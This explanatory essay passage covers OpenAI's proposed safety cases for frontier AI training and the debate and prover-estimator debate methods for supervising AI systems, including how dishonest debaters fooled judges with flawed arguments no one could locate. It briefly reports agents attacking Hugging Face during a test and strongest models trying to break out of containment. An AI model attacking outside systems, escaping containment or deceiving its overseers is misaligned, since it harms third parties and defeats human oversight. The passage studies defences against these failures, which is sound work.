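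OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea earlier, to training. After its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test that July, the company said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run in which a leading model learns by trial and reward. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems behave in new and complex ways at each level of ability. An argument about one AI model may not apply to the next, whereas an aircraft engineer can learn from thousands of flights by similar aircraft.

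The Indian Express points out in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that the proposals cover training but not the use of the finished model. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that he did not know whether they would be enough, but thought fully carrying them out would be a great improvement.

By November the company reported that it had introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection, designed so that if one fails, the others can still prevent or limit harm. But the layers may not fail independently, because a model capable enough to get past one may be more likely to get past the next. OpenAI looks for such weaknesses directly by having teams of its strongest models try to break out of its containment, although the company is again examining its own system.

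### Wrong arguments that neither side could fault

The search for defeaters works only if somebody can find the flaw. In 2018 the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed *debate*, a way to get help from AI. Two AI systems take opposite sides of a question too hard for a person to judge, and each tries to expose the other's mistakes.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One system writes a large program, and another says that a function in the program gives a wrong answer. They argue over that function, then over a single step in it, and finally over which version of some standard software the company uses. A human judge can look that up in a minute without understanding the rest of the code. As long as the honest side can always point to a false step, the judge needs to check only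 a small part of the argument.

Barnes and Christiano tested this with people as debaters and judges, using questions about physics. They fixed several problems, such as evasive answers and ambiguous wording, by changing the rules. But they found that the dishonest debater could often make a long argument that both debaters knew was wrong, although neither could say where. The honest debater could only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere. This is the same difficulty as with the false argument that a large composite number has no factors, but in ordinary language. They found no fix for it and no reliable way to tell these arguments from honest ones.

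The judge could not easily tell an honest argument from a dishonest one by checking a few steps, because almost every step in a dishonest argument was also right. Honest arguments were also long. The researchers partly wrote out two, and each had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument complete. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure about a single claim, which the researchers thought was probably too much to ask.

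They concluded that a judge can trust an argument if it is small enough to search completely, or if it would still hold with a few mistakes in it. Suppose that an argument has 1,000 steps and the judge checks 50 at random. If one false step would ruin the conclusion, he has a 5 per cent chance of finding it. If the conclusion holds unless at least 100 steps are false, then whenever it fails he has more than a 99 per cent chance of finding a false step. Finding no false steps therefore gives him strong evidence for the conclusion in the second case, but almost none in the first.

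Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments of either kind. They point out that experts are often right to be 90 per cent sure of an answer even though they cannot write out an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. Part of what an expert knows comes from long experience rather than a chain of reasons.

### Prover-estimator debate

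Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One system, the *prover*, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the *estimator*, assigns each a probability of being true. The prover then chooses one of these claims and rates its probability as too high, too low or about right. The two systems repeat the process on the chosen claim until they reach one that a person can judge. The prover gains points if it was right about the direction of the estimator's error and loses points if it was wrong.

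Suppose a dishonest prover offers 100 claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can say that the whole argument fails and still give each claim a 99 per cent chance of being true. This is consistent, just as one can be sure that the sorites goes wrong while being almost sure of every step. Whichever claim the prover picks will probably be true, and the estimate will be off by only one percentage point. If the prover repeats this with 100 smaller claims, the estimate will be off by a hundredth of that. The prover gains almost nothing, because it has to know where the estimator is wrong to score.

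The main theorem gives two guarantees. They depend on a number ρ, which measures how sensitive an argument is to errors in its parts, and on *d*, the number of levels into which the prover breaks the claim down:

average score of an honest prover with a suitable argument ≥ 1/ρ^(*d*+1)

average score of any prover against a good estimator ≤ P(the prover's answer is right)/ρ^(*d*+1) + η

Here η is a small allowance that the estimator can reduce by doing more computing. The first guarantee applies to nearly all the questions in the training set. The second holds even if the prover uses long arguments in which nobody can find a flaw. Together, they let a developer rely on the prover's average score, which can stay close to 1/ρ^(*d*+1) only if its answers are nearly always right.

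The first guarantee requires the argument to be *stable*, which means that if each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the of the conclusion changing is at most ρ × ε, however the errors are related. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies favour. If 400 out of 600 studies favour it, at least 100 of those 400 would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear. If each has a chance ε of being wrong, the expected number of wrong ones is 400ε, so the chance that 100 or more are wrong is at most 400ε/100, or 4ε. The argument therefore has ρ = 4, and if each study has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal error, the conclusion has at most a 4 per cent chance of changing. By contrast, a proof with 400 steps that must all be right has ρ = 400.

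The estimator will defeat an unstable argument even when it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this for the sake of safety, since the rules provide no way to distinguish a true argument of this kind from a false one. A developer who used the method would sometimes lose a good answer but would not reward bad ones.

The guarantees have other conditions. An honest prover must know the right answer to every smaller claim that might come up. The estimator must have access to the prover's knowledge, or the prover could hide something from it. Irving said in a discussion of the work that he would not expect the method to hold against a much stronger or very different model. The estimator also needs computing power that, in the proof, grows in proportion to 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of claims at each level. That factor is 4,096 for four claims and about a billion for ten, so the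 method is practical only if the prover uses a few claims at a time. The developers must also train the systems until neither can do better by changing its strategy, and the theorem does not provide a way to do that with real language models.

Much depends on whether stable arguments exist for the questions that matter. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explain in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary of the first version, that a prover can construct a stable argument when enough independent pieces of evidence support the answer. They leave open how often people can find such evidence in practice. A judge would also have to tell whether the evidence is independent, as with the two arguments in a safety case.

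Elizabeth Barnes, who ran the original trials, praised the mathematics but did not think it should change anyone's view of the problem much. Her concern had always been how to recognise honest arguments that are long and fragile, and the new rules reject those along with the dishonest ones. She did not think the method solved the examples from her trials, though she said the honest debaters might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Irving agreed with much of this and hoped for more trials with people.

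The theorem itself contained a mistake. The first version defined stability by how likely each claim is given the others, and the main proof did not work with that definition. Three researchers found the error, corrected the definition to use the probability of each claim by itself, and joined the paper as authors. The revised version appeared in July 2026, about a year after the first. Specialists could examine the argument all that time, as they could with Kempe's proof, but here they were able to repair it.

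The proof also assumes the human judge's answers are correct. A reader asked what would happen if judges had a consistent bias, such as rating pleasant claims as more probable. Irving replied that this could make the whole method unsafe, although other rules might protect against some kinds of bias. He was especially worried about organisations that plan to use methods like debate to supervise AI systems doing safety research, because "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work". The judges in Yudkowsky's essay contest had this kind of bias, and a debate they judged would reward the reassuring answer.
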